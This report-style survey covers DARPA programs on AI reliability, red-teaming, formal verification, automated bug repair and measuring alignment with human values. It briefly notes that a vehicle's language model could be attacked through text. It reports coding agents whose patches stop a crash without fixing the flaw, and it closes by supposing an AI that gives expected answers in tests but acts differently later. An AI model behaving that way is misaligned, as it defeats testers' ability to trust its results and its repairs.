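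Jensen and colleagues point out that such tests are hard to score because robustness is relative. A vehicle whose average speed falls from 20 to 10 km/h in fog looks fragile, but most of that loss was unavoidable if the best possible driver could manage only 12 km/h. Testers therefore need to estimate how a good system would perform in the new conditions, as well as measure the vehicle's performance before the change. They also have to keep the new conditions secret, because developers could otherwise train their systems on them.

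Competency-Aware Machine Learning had a more modest goal, which was to build systems that "know what they know". Jensen and colleagues, who use that phrase, describe learning systems that work remarkably well in familiar conditions, then fail suddenly while still expressing high confidence. A system that recognized its limits would warn its operator before it failed. Testers could check whether such warnings were well calibrated, as IARPA's tournaments did with human forecasts. Jensen and colleagues give the aims of both programs but no scores, so we can't tell from their account whether either succeeded.

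Large language models make it hard to say what counts as new. A situation that a tester intends as new may already be described in the training data of a model trained on much of the public internet, and a tester without access to that data can't rule this out. It also matters more that these models can predict where they will fail, because people are bad at predicting it. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) cites a finding that people predicted GPT-4's performance only slightly better than chance, and another that human predictions become less reliable as models become more capable.

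The same work describes a partial remedy called an assessor, a second model trained on records of where the first succeeded and failed. In one study, assessors predicted language models' results across more than 100 kinds of task better than the models' own confidence did. This is encouraging for operators but complicates DARPA's idea, since it suggests that a separate model may assess a model's competence better than the model itself can.

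### AIQ and the search for a guarantee

Since 2025, AI Quantified (AIQ) has tried to give such predictions a mathematical basis. Its manager, Patrick Shafto, objects to testing AI with quizzes, the way people test one another. A student who answers a question correctly can usually answer a reworded version too, but DARPA warns that slight rewording can completely change a chatbot's answer. A high quiz score therefore doesn't guarantee that a chatbot will answer the next question correctly.

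DARPA's solicitation *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024) sets three levels of difficulty. At the lowest, researchers predict how a model will do on specific problems close to ones it has already attempted. At the next, they predict its performance on a class of problems, such as logical reasoning, from the skills the class requires. At the highest, they look for properties of a model's design that show which of several models will suit a class best, ideally before anyone has trained the models.

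One mathematical tool that the solicitation suggests for the lowest level is Lipschitz continuity, a limit on how fast a function's output can change:

difference between outputs ≤ L × difference between inputs

If L is 2 and two wordings of a question are 0.01 apart, the model's outputs can differ by at most 0.02. If the first answer is correct by a margin of more than 0.02, the second must also be correct and doesn't need to be tested. However, the distance between sentences is hard to measure, since adding a single "not" barely changes the wording but reverses the meaning. The guarantee is also useless if the smallest L anyone can prove is enormous.

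The solicitation attributes some apparent surprises in AI to bad scoring. Suppose a model has to write a ten-digit answer and gets credit only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right 80 percent of the time, independently, its score is 0.8^10, or 11 percent. The score rises to 35 percent at 90 percent accuracy per digit, and to 90 percent at 99 percent accuracy. The score seems to jump while the underlying skill improves steadily, so someone who tracked accuracy per digit would have predicted the jump.

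For specific problems, the goal is to predict a model's test result to within 5 percent. Evaluators might hide some of the model's results, ask the researchers to predict them from the rest, and repeat this with different results hidden. This test is clear and demanding for an average score but far too loose for rare failures, which matter more than the average in a system that chooses targets. If researchers predict 99 percent success and the true figure is 95 percent, they meet the goal even though the model fails five times as often as they predicted.

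AIQ doesn't let any organisation do both the mathematics and the evaluation. The program has two 18-month phases. SRI International won a contract in May 2025, according to SAM Daily's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* (2025). Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) announced $3.7 million for a toolkit called MAGNET, which tests the mathematicians' predictions on large datasets and full-scale models. Kitware has also designed "evaluation cards" that record each test's claim and conditions, so that a developer can't widen the claim afterwards.

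The program's early work is closer to predicting performance than guaranteeing it. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (November 2026), which AIQ helped fund, is about estimating benchmark results from incomplete stores of earlier answers. That would be useful because testing large models is expensive, but an estimate can be good on average and still be wrong in a particular case. Unlike CLARA, which aims to prove individual answers from explicit rules, AIQ tries to establish how often a model will be right.

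AIQ is the only one of the six programs designed around generative AI, so its premise still holds for language models, but its methods are harder to apply to the newest ones. The solicitation named openly available models such as Llama and Phi-2, whose inner workings researchers can study, and described a plan to imitate closed models by modifying open ones. The most capable models of late 2026 are closed, and many work as agents that take long series of actions. A guarantee about a single answer provides little assurance about a late step in such a series, because that step depends on all the earlier ones.

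### SABER and attacks outside the laboratory

AIQ's mathematicians need to know a great deal about a model, whereas SABER, which began making awards in 2026, grew out of a concern that research on attacks has assumed an enemy with too much knowledge and control. In a typical laboratory study, the attacker has the model's weights and can alter its input exactly. On a battlefield, the attacker may have to steal the weights first, and glare, rain or an odd camera angle may spoil a patch designed to fool the model. Laboratory results therefore show the worst an attack could do. DARPA's *SABER* says the real risks to military AI "remain largely unknown".

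DARPA's SABER program is building a red team to attack systems the military could field within one to three years. Nathaniel Bastian, the Army officer who manages it, argues in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that testers have focused too much on the model. An enemy could also interfere with the sensors, communications or retraining data. The red team gets no passwords or model weights in advance, but according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), it will receive varying amounts of information to show how much difference the information makes.

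There are two nine-month exercises. In one, the red team tries to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle on its way to a destination. In the other, it tries to make drones fail in missions such as reconnaissance. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025) scores the red team with this formula:

effectiveness = 1 / (a × P + b × T + c × C)

P is the system's performance under attack as a share of its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of the attack, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The weights a, b and c reflect what matters in the exercise. The red team's first experiment uses existing tools and sets a baseline. The team's score should then be 10 percent higher by the third month, 20 percent by the sixth and 40 percent by the ninth.

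Suppose the three weights are each one third, and the first attack cuts a vehicle's speed to 80 percent of normal, with time and cost both at 0.6. The score is 1 / (2.0 / 3) = 1.5. If the red team halves the time and cost but slows the vehicle no further, the score rises 43 percent, to 1 / (1.4 / 3) = 2.14. The program would have met its final target without finding any way to do more damage. The formula makes some sense because cheap, quick attacks worry commanders, but readers of the results will need to see P separately. A rising score also shows only that the attackers have improved, and SABER has no matching target for making the vehicles safer.

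BAE Systems won a contract on 1 February 2026, according to SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026). In May, Kitware (2026) announced $4 million for work on physical attacks and field tests. If the schedule starts from BAE's award, the first exercise will end in about February 2027. Some of the work is secret, so the public may never see the most worrying results.

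SABER tests systems that classify or interpret what their sensors detect, and deliberately excludes generative AI. Bastian's reason is that companies already employ red teams for language models, but not for older kinds of machine learning inside military vehicles. This division of labour is reasonable as long as the two kinds of system are used separately. If the Army gives its vehicles a language model that reads orders and plans routes, an enemy could attack through the text as well as the sensors. An exercise that measured only speed would miss an attack that sent a vehicle to the wrong place without slowing it.

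## Which DARPA prototypes reached practice, and by what route?

IARPA's forecasting methods beat their targets, but intelligence analysts made little use of them. Four DARPA programs got further toward practical use. One led to Apple's Siri, another protected drones and a helicopter from hackers, a third produced tools for detecting manipulated media, and the most recent produced AI systems that find and repair software flaws.

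These four successes are unusually well known, and most accounts of them come from DARPA, its contractors and the competing teams. They show how a prototype can reach practice and how much of the original work survives, but not how often this happens, because DARPA has run hundreds of programs.

### CALO and Siri

In 2003 DARPA awarded SRI, a research institute in California, $22 million for a software assistant that could learn, according to SRI's *75 Years of Innovation*. SRI called the project CALO. SRI's *Artificial intelligence* puts the project's full cost at $150 million over five years, with more than 300 researchers from 22 institutions. The researchers wanted CALO to reason, learn from experience, take instructions, explain what it was doing and cope with surprises. HuffPost describes CALO as a helper on a personal computer that would watch people work and learn which colleagues,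 projects and topics mattered to them.

SRI set up Siri as a separate company in 2007. The company raised $24 million, and Apple bought it in April 2010, according to SRI's *Siri*. Apple built the assistant into the iPhone 4S in October 2011, eight years after DARPA's award.

Only part of CALO reached practice. Roush (2010), in *The Story of Siri, from Birth at SRI to Acquisition by Apple*, cites SRI's Norman Winarsky as saying that Siri licensed just a small part of the project's intellectual property. Roush also reports that Adam Cheyer left SRI to run the new company's engineering and that Tom Gruber, a user experience specialist, joined its founding team.

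Siri's founders did not at first expect to launch with speech recognition, which became its best-known feature, according to Roush. By 2009, speech recognition from Vlingo and Nuance had become good enough for most requests, and the latest iPhone had the processing power and bandwidth to support it. Speech helped because people disliked typing on small screens. By one estimate, each extra click halved the number of people who carried on, so only one in eight would get past three clicks. Nuance was itself an SRI spin-off, and DARPA's earlier speech programs may have helped the whole industry, but the progress in speech recognition can't be credited to CALO.

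Apple kept the idea of one assistant that carries out requests made in everyday language. The Siri of 2011 could send a message or set an alarm, but it neither learned office work by watching its owner nor explained its reasoning. Those abilities were harder to build, and few phone buyers were asking for them. They were also the parts of CALO closest to DARPA's later work on explanation and unfamiliar situations, so Siri, the program's greatest commercial success, did little for reliability research.

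### HACMS and the seL4 kernel

Kathleen Fisher managed the first half of High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a program on hard-to-hack software. In 2013 the program's red team broke into the Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized Boeing helicopter that can fly itself. The attackers could have crashed it or sent it anywhere.

In vehicles like this, a flaw in one component can give an attacker control of the rest. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* describes how attackers hacked into a conventional drone through its video camera. They then overwrote the encryption keys that protected its link to the ground, took control and flew it to their own base.

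HACMS used formal methods, which are mathematical proofs about software that a computer can check. The approach worked roughly like this:

1. Engineers divided the vehicle's software into components and specified which ones could communicate. The camera, for example, had no reason to touch the encryption keys.
2. They checked that this design had the security properties they wanted.
3. They wrote components in programming languages that rule out common kinds of flaw.
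4. A small core program, the seL4 microkernel, kept the components apart and allowed only the communication in the design. Its developers had proved that its code enforces such limits.
5. Software tools built the final system from the checked design, which left less room for human error.

Someone who broke into the camera would then control the camera but not the drone.

The program's division of work also helped with adoption. Fisher explains in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that all the researchers could use a small quadcopter, but only Boeing's engineers had access to the helicopter. Researchers developed their tools on the quadcopter, and Boeing's engineers then had to make them work on the helicopter.

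Every 18 months the aircraft team gave its quadcopter software to attackers from the research firm Draper and the security company AIS. By May 2016 the attackers had not broken into anything HACMS had developed, according to Aviation Today's *DARPA Program Makes Progress with Aircraft Cyber Security Research* (2016). However, DARPA says its simulated attacks did expose weaknesses that engineers could fix before deployment.

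*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes a February 2017 test in which the Little Bird flew a mission around the hills near Mesa, Arizona, and its software had to withstand cyberattacks during the flight. A safety pilot was aboard but never touched the controls. In August 2021 DARPA took the quadcopter to DEF CON, a hackers' conference, and invited people to attack it. Gernot (2021), writing for the seL4 team, announced that the attackers had failed completely.

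A failed attack shows only that those attackers found no way in during the time they had. The proofs are stronger evidence, but they cover only the properties that engineers wrote down. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) describes security flaws in MAVLink, a common protocol for messages between drones and ground stations, and a kind of attack that threatens even aircraft built with HACMS methods. Isolating components limits the damage a bad one can do, but it doesn't verify that a command arriving through the proper channel is genuine or wise.

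An Australian research group had built and verified the seL4 kernel before HACMS began, so DARPA's main contribution was to show that the kernel could protect a real aircraft. The group released seL4 as open-source software in July 2014, according to Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM*. Eleven years later, Collins Aerospace (2025) reported its first integration of seL4 with its mission software for unmanned aircraft. The integration was part of PROVERS, DARPA's later program on software proofs, and Darren Cofer, one of the company's engineers, had worked on HACMS. The kernel spread more easily than the method for using it, because a company can download seL4 for free but still has to divide up its own software and decide what each part may do.

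HACMS is an obvious precedent for proposals to build AI systems that come with proofs of safety, since it showed that proofs can protect a working vehicle. But AI systems are harder to verify than a microkernel, which engineers can specify exactly and keep small enough to prove correct. Nobody can yet specify "causes no serious harm" that precisely, and a large neural network has billions of learned parameters.

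A more modest use of HACMS carries over much better. Engineers could isolate an untrusted AI model in a compartment and prove what it can access, rather than what it will decide. A route-planning model could then propose a flight path but could not alter the encryption keys or the boundaries of the permitted area, though it might still choose a terrible route within those boundaries.

### Semantic Forensics

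Semantic Forensics ran from 2020 to 2024 and covered manipulated text, images, sound and video. DARPA's *Semantic Forensics* lists three tasks for its software:

- detection, or deciding whether someone has generated or altered an item
- attribution, or working out whether it comes from a particular person or organisation
- characterisation, or judging whether someone made it for a malicious purpose

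The word "semantic" refers to mistakes of meaning, such as a portrait in which the earrings don't match. Characterisation is the most ambitious task, because the same altered photograph can be a joke or part of a fraud.

DARPA handed parts of the work to other organisations. In March 2024 it called on companies and universities to build on its investment, opened a catalogue of free tools, and announced AI FORCE, a series of small public contests in detecting AI-generated images. The Digital Safety Research Institute then took over the contests and their associated research grants, as DARPA's *Furthering Deepfake Defenses* explains. The institute is part of UL Research Institutes, a non-profit affiliated with the company whose UL safety mark appears on electrical goods. DARPA kept trying to get the existing tools into government and commercial use, according to Defence Connect's *Deepfake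 protection partnership announced between DARPA and DSRI*. It later hired a company, Aptima, to turn them into products for industry, as reported in Biometric Update's *DARPA taps Aptima to bring media forensics to market amid deepfake surge*.

These arrangements show who maintains the tools but not how well they work. A detector learns the traces that existing generators leave, and a new generator may not leave them, so an accuracy score from 2024 would be of little use to a newsroom checking images and video made in late 2026. HACMS had less of this problem because a proof about seL4 stays valid until someone changes the code or the hardware it assumes. The contests are a sensible response, provided the institute keeps adding material from the newest generators. But they focus on spotting synthetic images, so the harder questions of who made something and why may get less attention than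 they did under DARPA.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA again offered prizes, as it had for its desert races, in the AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025. Together with ARPA-H, the government's health research agency, it asked teams to build systems that could find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. Seven of the 42 teams reached the final.

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, give the fullest account of the final. Several of them worked with finalist teams, but the group had access to the organisers' records and all seven systems' code. The systems ran by themselves for about 143 hours, and each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language models. The organisers planted 63 flaws in real programs, such as the network analyser Wireshark. They wrote most of the flaws by hand so that a model could not recall the answers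 from its training data.

| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| An input that proves a flaw by making the program crash or misbehave | 1 to 2 |
| A patch that removes the flaw and keeps the program working | 3 to 6 |
| A verdict on whether another tool's warning is correct | 0.5 to 1 |
| A bundle linking the findings about one flaw | −7 to 7 |

Early submissions earned the most points. A team that completed every task immediately for a single flaw could earn 16 points, only two of them for proving that the flaw existed, which reflected DARPA's view that developers need repairs more than reports of flaws. Teams lost part of their score for inaccurate submissions, about 6 percent if half were wrong.

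DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the teams together found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. It says they patched 68 percent of the flaws identified, but 43 is 68 percent of all 63 flaws and 80 percent of those found. Team Atlanta won $4 million, Trail of Bits $3 million and Theori $1.5 million. DARPA puts prizes over the whole competition at more than $29 million.

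The most widely quoted cost figure for AIxCC is an average of $152 per task. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that a "task" could be any successful submission, including a judgment on someone else's warning. The teams spent $359,000 in the final, including $82,000 on language models, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 patched flaws. That is too high an estimate of the cost of finding and fixing one flaw, because several teams often repaired the same one, but $152 is far too low. Neither figure includes the prizes or the two years of development.

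Team Atlanta scored 393 points and Trail of Bits 219. Much of the gap opened after the systems from Trail of Bits and Theori stopped working partway through the competition. Theori also lost 16 points for inaccuracy and finished only nine points behind second place.

Zhang and colleagues tested simpler methods under laboratory conditions to judge how hard the flaws were to find and fix. Ordinary fuzzing, which runs a program on varied inputs until one makes it fail, found 34 of the 63 flaws. Claude Code, a general coding agent running an older model, correctly patched 33 when given an input that triggered each flaw. A system that applied such basic methods reliably would have placed in the top three. The ranking depended as much on keeping the software running as on sophisticated methods. The AI still made a difference, because the finalists found 22 flaws that fuzzing missed, many of which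 could be triggered only by an input with a complicated format.

### From competition code to working tools

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA announced 18 in August 2025, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25. Woeste reports in *Hack to the Future* that engineers reproduced all 27 candidates they received, but that some weren't security problems. One project, for instance, warns users to expect any kind of error when it processes a document, so an input that causes one is not a security flaw.

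All seven teams released their code. More than half a year later, Chin, Kim and colleagues found in *OSS-CRS* that the systems were "largely unusable outside their original teams". The teams had built them for the competition's cloud service, which no longer existed. The winning system needed more than 20 virtual machines, and combining one team's flaw finder with another's patcher was difficult. Chin and colleagues were promoting their own solution, a free framework that runs such systems on ordinary computers, but they support their diagnosis with a detailed comparison of all seven. They moved the winning system to the framework and used it to find ten previously unknown bugs in eight projects. *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (Diecks, 2026) reports that the Open Source Security Foundation adopted the framework in April 2026.

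DARPA and ARPA-H also offered the finalists another $1.4 million to use their systems on important real software. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by March 2026 the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, and had earned $830,000. One of the less successful finalists, FuzzingBrain, has since found 62 flaws in 26 projects. By Woeste's count, maintainers have confirmed 43 and fixed 36. Their confirmation is better evidence of usefulness than the competition score, because they are responsible for the software.

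Operators of power, water and other critical infrastructure, whom DARPA had most wanted to help, have been slower to adopt the prototypes. Theori had signed agreements with fewer than five of them. Some thought their own security staff were sufficient, and others couldn't get permission. Trail of Bits works with the Department of Health and Human Services to find flaws in medical devices. It had to build an entirely new system because the competition had supplied readable source code, and medical devices usually contain only machine code.

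### What do these systems add to general models?

General models now do much of this work themselves. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release. It found that Mythos was much better than earlier models at exploiting flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but that its improvement at finding them was less certain. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Other AI tools had already searched curl, which suggests that models were good at finding flaws before Mythos.

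General coding agents have also overtaken the competition's systems at repair. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, gave eleven agents 213 flaws to patch, including these four:

| Agent | Stopped the original crash | Passed all security and behaviour tests |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, a general coding agent | 97% | 59% |
| Atlantis (Team Atlanta) | 92% | 48% |
| Buttercup (Trail of Bits) | 72% | 43% |
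| RoboDuck (Theori) | 47% | 30% |

Codex, Buttercup and RoboDuck all ran on the same model, while Atlantis could use that model and another, with up to four times the budget. Shen and colleagues blame designs that made up for the weaknesses of older models. For example, one part of Atlantis can change only a single function at a time, which now restricts a model that could explore the whole program. *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (2026) is more favourable to specialised tools. It found that general agents repaired a wider range of the flaws used in the competition, but agents designed for patching were more efficient.

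PatchBench gave each agent an input that triggered the flaw, so it did not test whether agents could find flaws or prove they existed. Its results show why proof and checking still matter. More than a third of Codex's patches stopped the original crash but failed a fuller test, often because Codex added a check where the program crashed without fixing the underlying mistake. Buttercup stopped one crash by deleting the feature that caused it. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet likewise found in *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* that two frontier models seldom produced complete and correct repairs for six serious flaws.

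AI tools now produce bug reports faster than people can check them. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. Curl ended its bug bounty after AI-written submissions overwhelmed its reviewers. The competition's most lasting contribution is therefore probably its standard for a useful report, which must include an input that proves the flaw and a tested repair. Developers can apply that standard to reports from any model.

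The finalists also claim that their systems are cheaper than general models. Trent Brunson of Trail of Bits, which makes a rival tool, told Cybersecurity Dive that a company might spend $50,000 to $75,000 on a general model and find only trivial bugs. But Chin and colleagues warn that one of the competition systems can cost more than $1,000 an hour without spending limits.

### Comparing the routes

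| Route | What travelled | Time taken | What fell away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spin-off company | CALO's assistant, as Siri | 8 years from DARPA's award to the iPhone | Learning by observation, explanations |
| Open-source tool | seL4 | 11 years from release to Collins's first integration | Much of the design method around it |
| Testing institute | The Semantic Forensics contests | About 4 years from the program's start | Much of the work on source and intent |
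| Open-source foundation | A framework for the AI Cyber Challenge systems | Under 3 years from the competition's launch | The original cloud setup |
| Government buyer | Trail of Bits' skill at finding flaws | Under 3 years from the competition's launch | The competition system itself |

The spin-off reached by far the most people but kept the least of the work DARPA had funded. Open-source release kept more of it, but while a licence let others use the code, someone still had to make it work elsewhere, usually someone who had helped build it. Cofer's company adopted seL4, members of Team Atlanta rebuilt their own system, and Kitware, which had assembled the toolkit from DARPA's explainable AI program, won the later contract to maintain it.

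People can also bring a program's ideas to a company without bringing any code. Two of the ten researchers behind the OSS-CRS framework now list Microsoft as an employer, and a count of adopted prototypes would not include whatever they contribute there. A standards body could in principle have a wider effect than any of these routes by making a test a condition of sale. Of the four cases, the institute that runs the media contests comes closest to this, but it can only invite developers to enter.

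Only Siri found customers who would pay for all the work that followed the research. Outside the consumer market, the government kept paying to get prototypes adopted. DARPA funded Collins's work on seL4 through PROVERS, hired Aptima to sell the forensic tools, and helped fund the extra prizes for fixing real software.

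## How did DARPA turn human values into something to measure?

In the AI Cyber Challenge, DARPA could test a claimed flaw by checking whether a program crashed. No such check exists for the choice a medic makes with two wounded patients and time to treat only one. Experienced medics may disagree about whom to treat, and nobody can prove either choice wrong.

DARPA has two programs that try to measure such decisions anyway. In the Moment (ITM) measures how closely an algorithm's choices resemble a particular person's, and whether people will then let the algorithm decide. ASIMOV is meant to measure how ethically difficult a situation is, and whether an autonomous weapon or vehicle is ready for it.

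An earlier program, URSA, relied on advisers rather than scores. According to DARPA's *URSA*, the program was meant to help soldiers distinguish hostile people from civilians in cities. Its manager, Philip Root, formed an ethics advisory board at the start, a step he called a first (Defense One, *Here’s the Key Innovation in DARPA AI Project*, 2019). Root told Federal Computer Week (2019) that the legal and ethical work began before DARPA awarded any contracts. He worried that a drone buzzing in someone's face would provoke anger, which the system might mistake for hostility. Advisers can object to such a design while it is still easy to change, but they don't give later testers a number to check.

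### Trust as willingness to delegate

Matt Turek launched ITM in March 2022. The explainable AI program he had managed earlier tested whether people relied on a system when it was right, which assumes that somebody knows the right answer. In DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022), Turek borrowed a method from medical imaging that doesn't require a single right answer. Radiologists often disagree about where an organ ends, so testers check whether software draws its boundary within the range of the experts' boundaries. ITM would likewise check whether an algorithm's decisions fell within the range of experts' decisions.

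DARPA's 2022 solicitation *In the Moment (ITM)* defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate a difficult decision to an algorithm. The algorithm would make each choice without human approval. In one example, a senior surgeon who runs a military hospital tunes a triage algorithm to decide as the surgeon would. The surgeon would probably still be responsible for the algorithm's decisions.

DARPA planned separate teams to describe human decision-makers, build the algorithms, test them, and advise on law, ethics and policy. The advisers also had to draft a model for certifying triage algorithms.

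### From a medic's answers to a match score

The teams describe a person by a few attributes, such as a tendency to save as many lives as possible. To measure these attributes, researchers write triage scenarios that force a choice, and each expert answers alone. The researchers then test the algorithm on the same scenarios.

Suppose a medic has two patients with equally serious injuries. Adams is a soldier in the medic's unit and caused the accident. Baker is a soldier from another unit and got hurt trying to help. Two of ITM's attributes apply here. Merit focus means giving weight to who was to blame, and affiliation focus means favouring one's own unit. The medic's earlier answers give scores of 0.8 for merit and 0.3 for affiliation, on a scale from 0 to 1.

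In the method that Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes, a language model rates how strongly each option expresses each attribute. A simple calculation then picks the option closest to the medic's profile:

| | Merit focus | Affiliation focus | Distance from the medic | Match score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat Adams first | 0.1 | 0.9 | √(0.7² + 0.6²) = 0.92 | 0.35 |
| Treat Baker first | 0.9 | 0.1 | √(0.1² + 0.2²) = 0.22 | 0.84 |

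The match score in this example is 1 − d/√2, where d is the distance and √2 is the largest distance possible. The algorithm selects Baker for treatment first. For a medic who scored 0.4 for merit and 0.7 for affiliation, it would select Adams first, although the patients are the same.

One choice reveals little about a person, so Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, compared whole patterns of answers. When they had used a single number for each attribute, match scores bunched between about 0.3 and 0.5, even for answers designed to match perfectly. They switched to a measure called Jensen-Shannon divergence. If P is the person's pattern, Q is the algorithm's and M is the average of the two:

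divergence = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

Divergence ranges from 0 for identical patterns to 1 for patterns with nothing in common. Suppose a medic chooses to save the most lives in eight cases out of ten. An algorithm that does so in six cases has a divergence of 0.03, and an algorithm that does so in only one case has a divergence of 0.40.

This measure compares how often people make a kind of choice, but not in which cases. If the medic saves the most lives in cases 1 to 8 and the algorithm does so in cases 3 to 10, they disagree about four cases out of ten, yet the divergence is 0. DARPA had asked for algorithms that showed the same attributes in the same contexts, which is a harder test. Cohn and colleagues also estimated that the profiles needed 30 to 50 questions per person for each scenario, but they used far fewer and filled the gaps with statistical smoothing.

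### Can a language model adopt someone's values?

*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models could make decisions that reflect a given attribute, such as fairness or risk aversion, without retraining. Cognitive scientists wrote 62 triage scenarios covering six attributes. The researchers defined an attribute in each model's instructions and told the model to decide as someone high or low in that attribute would.

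They also tried a form of voting to make a model fair. They told it five times to be fair and five times to be unfair. Each answer it gave when told to be fair counted as a vote for the option it chose, and each answer it gave when told to be unfair counted as a vote against. If option A gets three votes for and four against, its total is −1. Option B then gets the other two votes for and one against, for a total of +1, so the model picks B.

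| Model | No instructions about values | Instructions | Instructions and voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (13 billion parameters) | 43.8 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 42.1 | 63.0 | 81.5 |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 45.9 | 56.8 | 73.9 |
| Falcon (7 billion) | 41.3 | 42.1 | 42.4 |

The scores, out of 100, combine accuracy when the target was high with accuracy when it was low, so a model that ignores the target can't do well at both. Three of the four models could clearly follow a description of a value, and today's much stronger models would probably do better. However, the writers designed the scenarios to make it obvious which answer expressed which value, and following a written definition of fairness is easier than working out how a particular surgeon would decide.

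### Do medics trust an AI that decides as they do?

DARPA's main test was whether medical staff would delegate to an aligned algorithm rather than a baseline, without knowing which was which. The target was 60 percent in the first phase. For the second phase, the solicitation gives 85 percent in a table but 80 percent in the text.

In an early trial with 32 medics, doctors, nurses and paramedics, Cohn and colleagues found no significant link between match scores and trust. They then simplified the scenarios and added estimates of each patient's injuries. In the next study, match scores predicted trust for one attribute, saving the most lives, but not for the other, which concerned patients' later quality of life. After the researchers changed how they scored the attributes and reanalysed the same data, match scores predicted trust for both. The new scoring may well be better, but it needs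 testing on new people because the researchers devised it after seeing a disappointing result.

McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, report stronger results from 64 military medical staff. Participants chose the aligned AI over the baseline in 85 percent of forced choices, enough to meet either version of the target. The attributes also predicted how people behaved in a virtual reality emergency, including whom they treated first, so the questions seem to measure more than how people answer questionnaires.

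But the correlation between match and trust was only about 0.22, so the match accounts for roughly 5 percent of the variation in trust. DARPA had wanted 0.5 by the end of the second phase, on a slightly different measure of correlation. The baseline was also easy to beat, because the solicitation let the teams that built the algorithms supply it, and it could be the same system with the attributes switched off. DARPA also planned to include an experienced human medic's decisions in the comparison, but McVay and colleagues report only comparisons between AI systems.

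Untrained people react similarly. In *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025) showed triage decisions to 263 civilians. When the AI made the same choice as the participant, the odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as high. Explanations helped most when the participant already agreed with the AI, which suggests that explanations reinforce trust more than they create it.

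None of these results shows that the trusted algorithm makes better decisions. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* describes two experiments in which people identified threats in a simulation and then heard an AI's opinion. The AI's advice was random, yet people changed their minds often enough to reduce their accuracy by about 20 percent. Trusting the AI was plainly a mistake in those experiments, but nobody can establish that in ITM's scenarios, because the program chose decisions with no agreed right answer.

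Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) repeated the approach with military medics in October 2025. The medics learned only afterwards that the "medic" they were judging was AI. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, published in March 2026, gives no results. The American program began its second phase in April 2025 and extended the work to cyber defence, where the competing values include keeping data secret and keeping systems running. In September 2025, DARPA acknowledged in the *Frequently Asked Questions* for a related call that it still needed to understand "what to align to".

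### ASIMOV and the difficulty of a situation

ASIMOV, short for Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values, builds tests rather than weapons or the software that controls them. The program measures how ethically difficult a situation is and how ready a machine is to handle it. For example, an armed drone watching a lone vehicle in open desert faces an easier case than one watching the same vehicle through smoke outside a crowded clinic, and a drone might be ready for the first case but not the second.

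In its solicitation, DARPA asked teams to break ethical values into parts, devise a way of testing each part, and turn the results into numbers. The intended output is a prototype benchmarking system. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Wanted* adds that the program should give military testers a common language for discussing ethical difficulty. DARPA awarded seven contracts, each for a different approach (DARPA, 2024). The recipients include the company CoVar (Oxford, *DARPA's ASIMOV seeks to develop Ethical Standards for Autonomous Systems*, 2025) and a team from Arizona State University and the University of New South Wales (ASU News, *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness*, 2025).

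Breaking values into parts helps testers find where a system fails, but combining the scores can hide the failure. Suppose a drone scores 0.95 on four values and 0.2 on recognising civilians. Its average of 0.8 looks respectable, even though nobody should arm the drone. Requiring a minimum score for each value would prevent this.

Disagreement is a harder problem. DARPA wants ASIMOV's measures to be objective, whereas ITM started from the fact that experts differ. If half of a group of military lawyers would allow a strike and half would forbid it, someone has to choose which answer the benchmark counts as correct. It might be more honest to treat the split as a sign that the case is difficult.

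### Two meanings of alignment

In ITM, alignment means fidelity to a chosen decision-maker. McVay and colleagues contrast this with the usual "universal and static" alignment, in which a developer trains one set of values into a model for everybody. Their version can change with the user and the task, which is useful for a hospital commander and allows for disagreement among reasonable people.

AI safety researchers usually use "alignment" more broadly, to mean that a system doesn't pursue harmful goals its operators never intended, even when nobody is watching. ITM's match score can't establish this, because a system that had learned to give the expected answers in tests could score perfectly and still act differently later.

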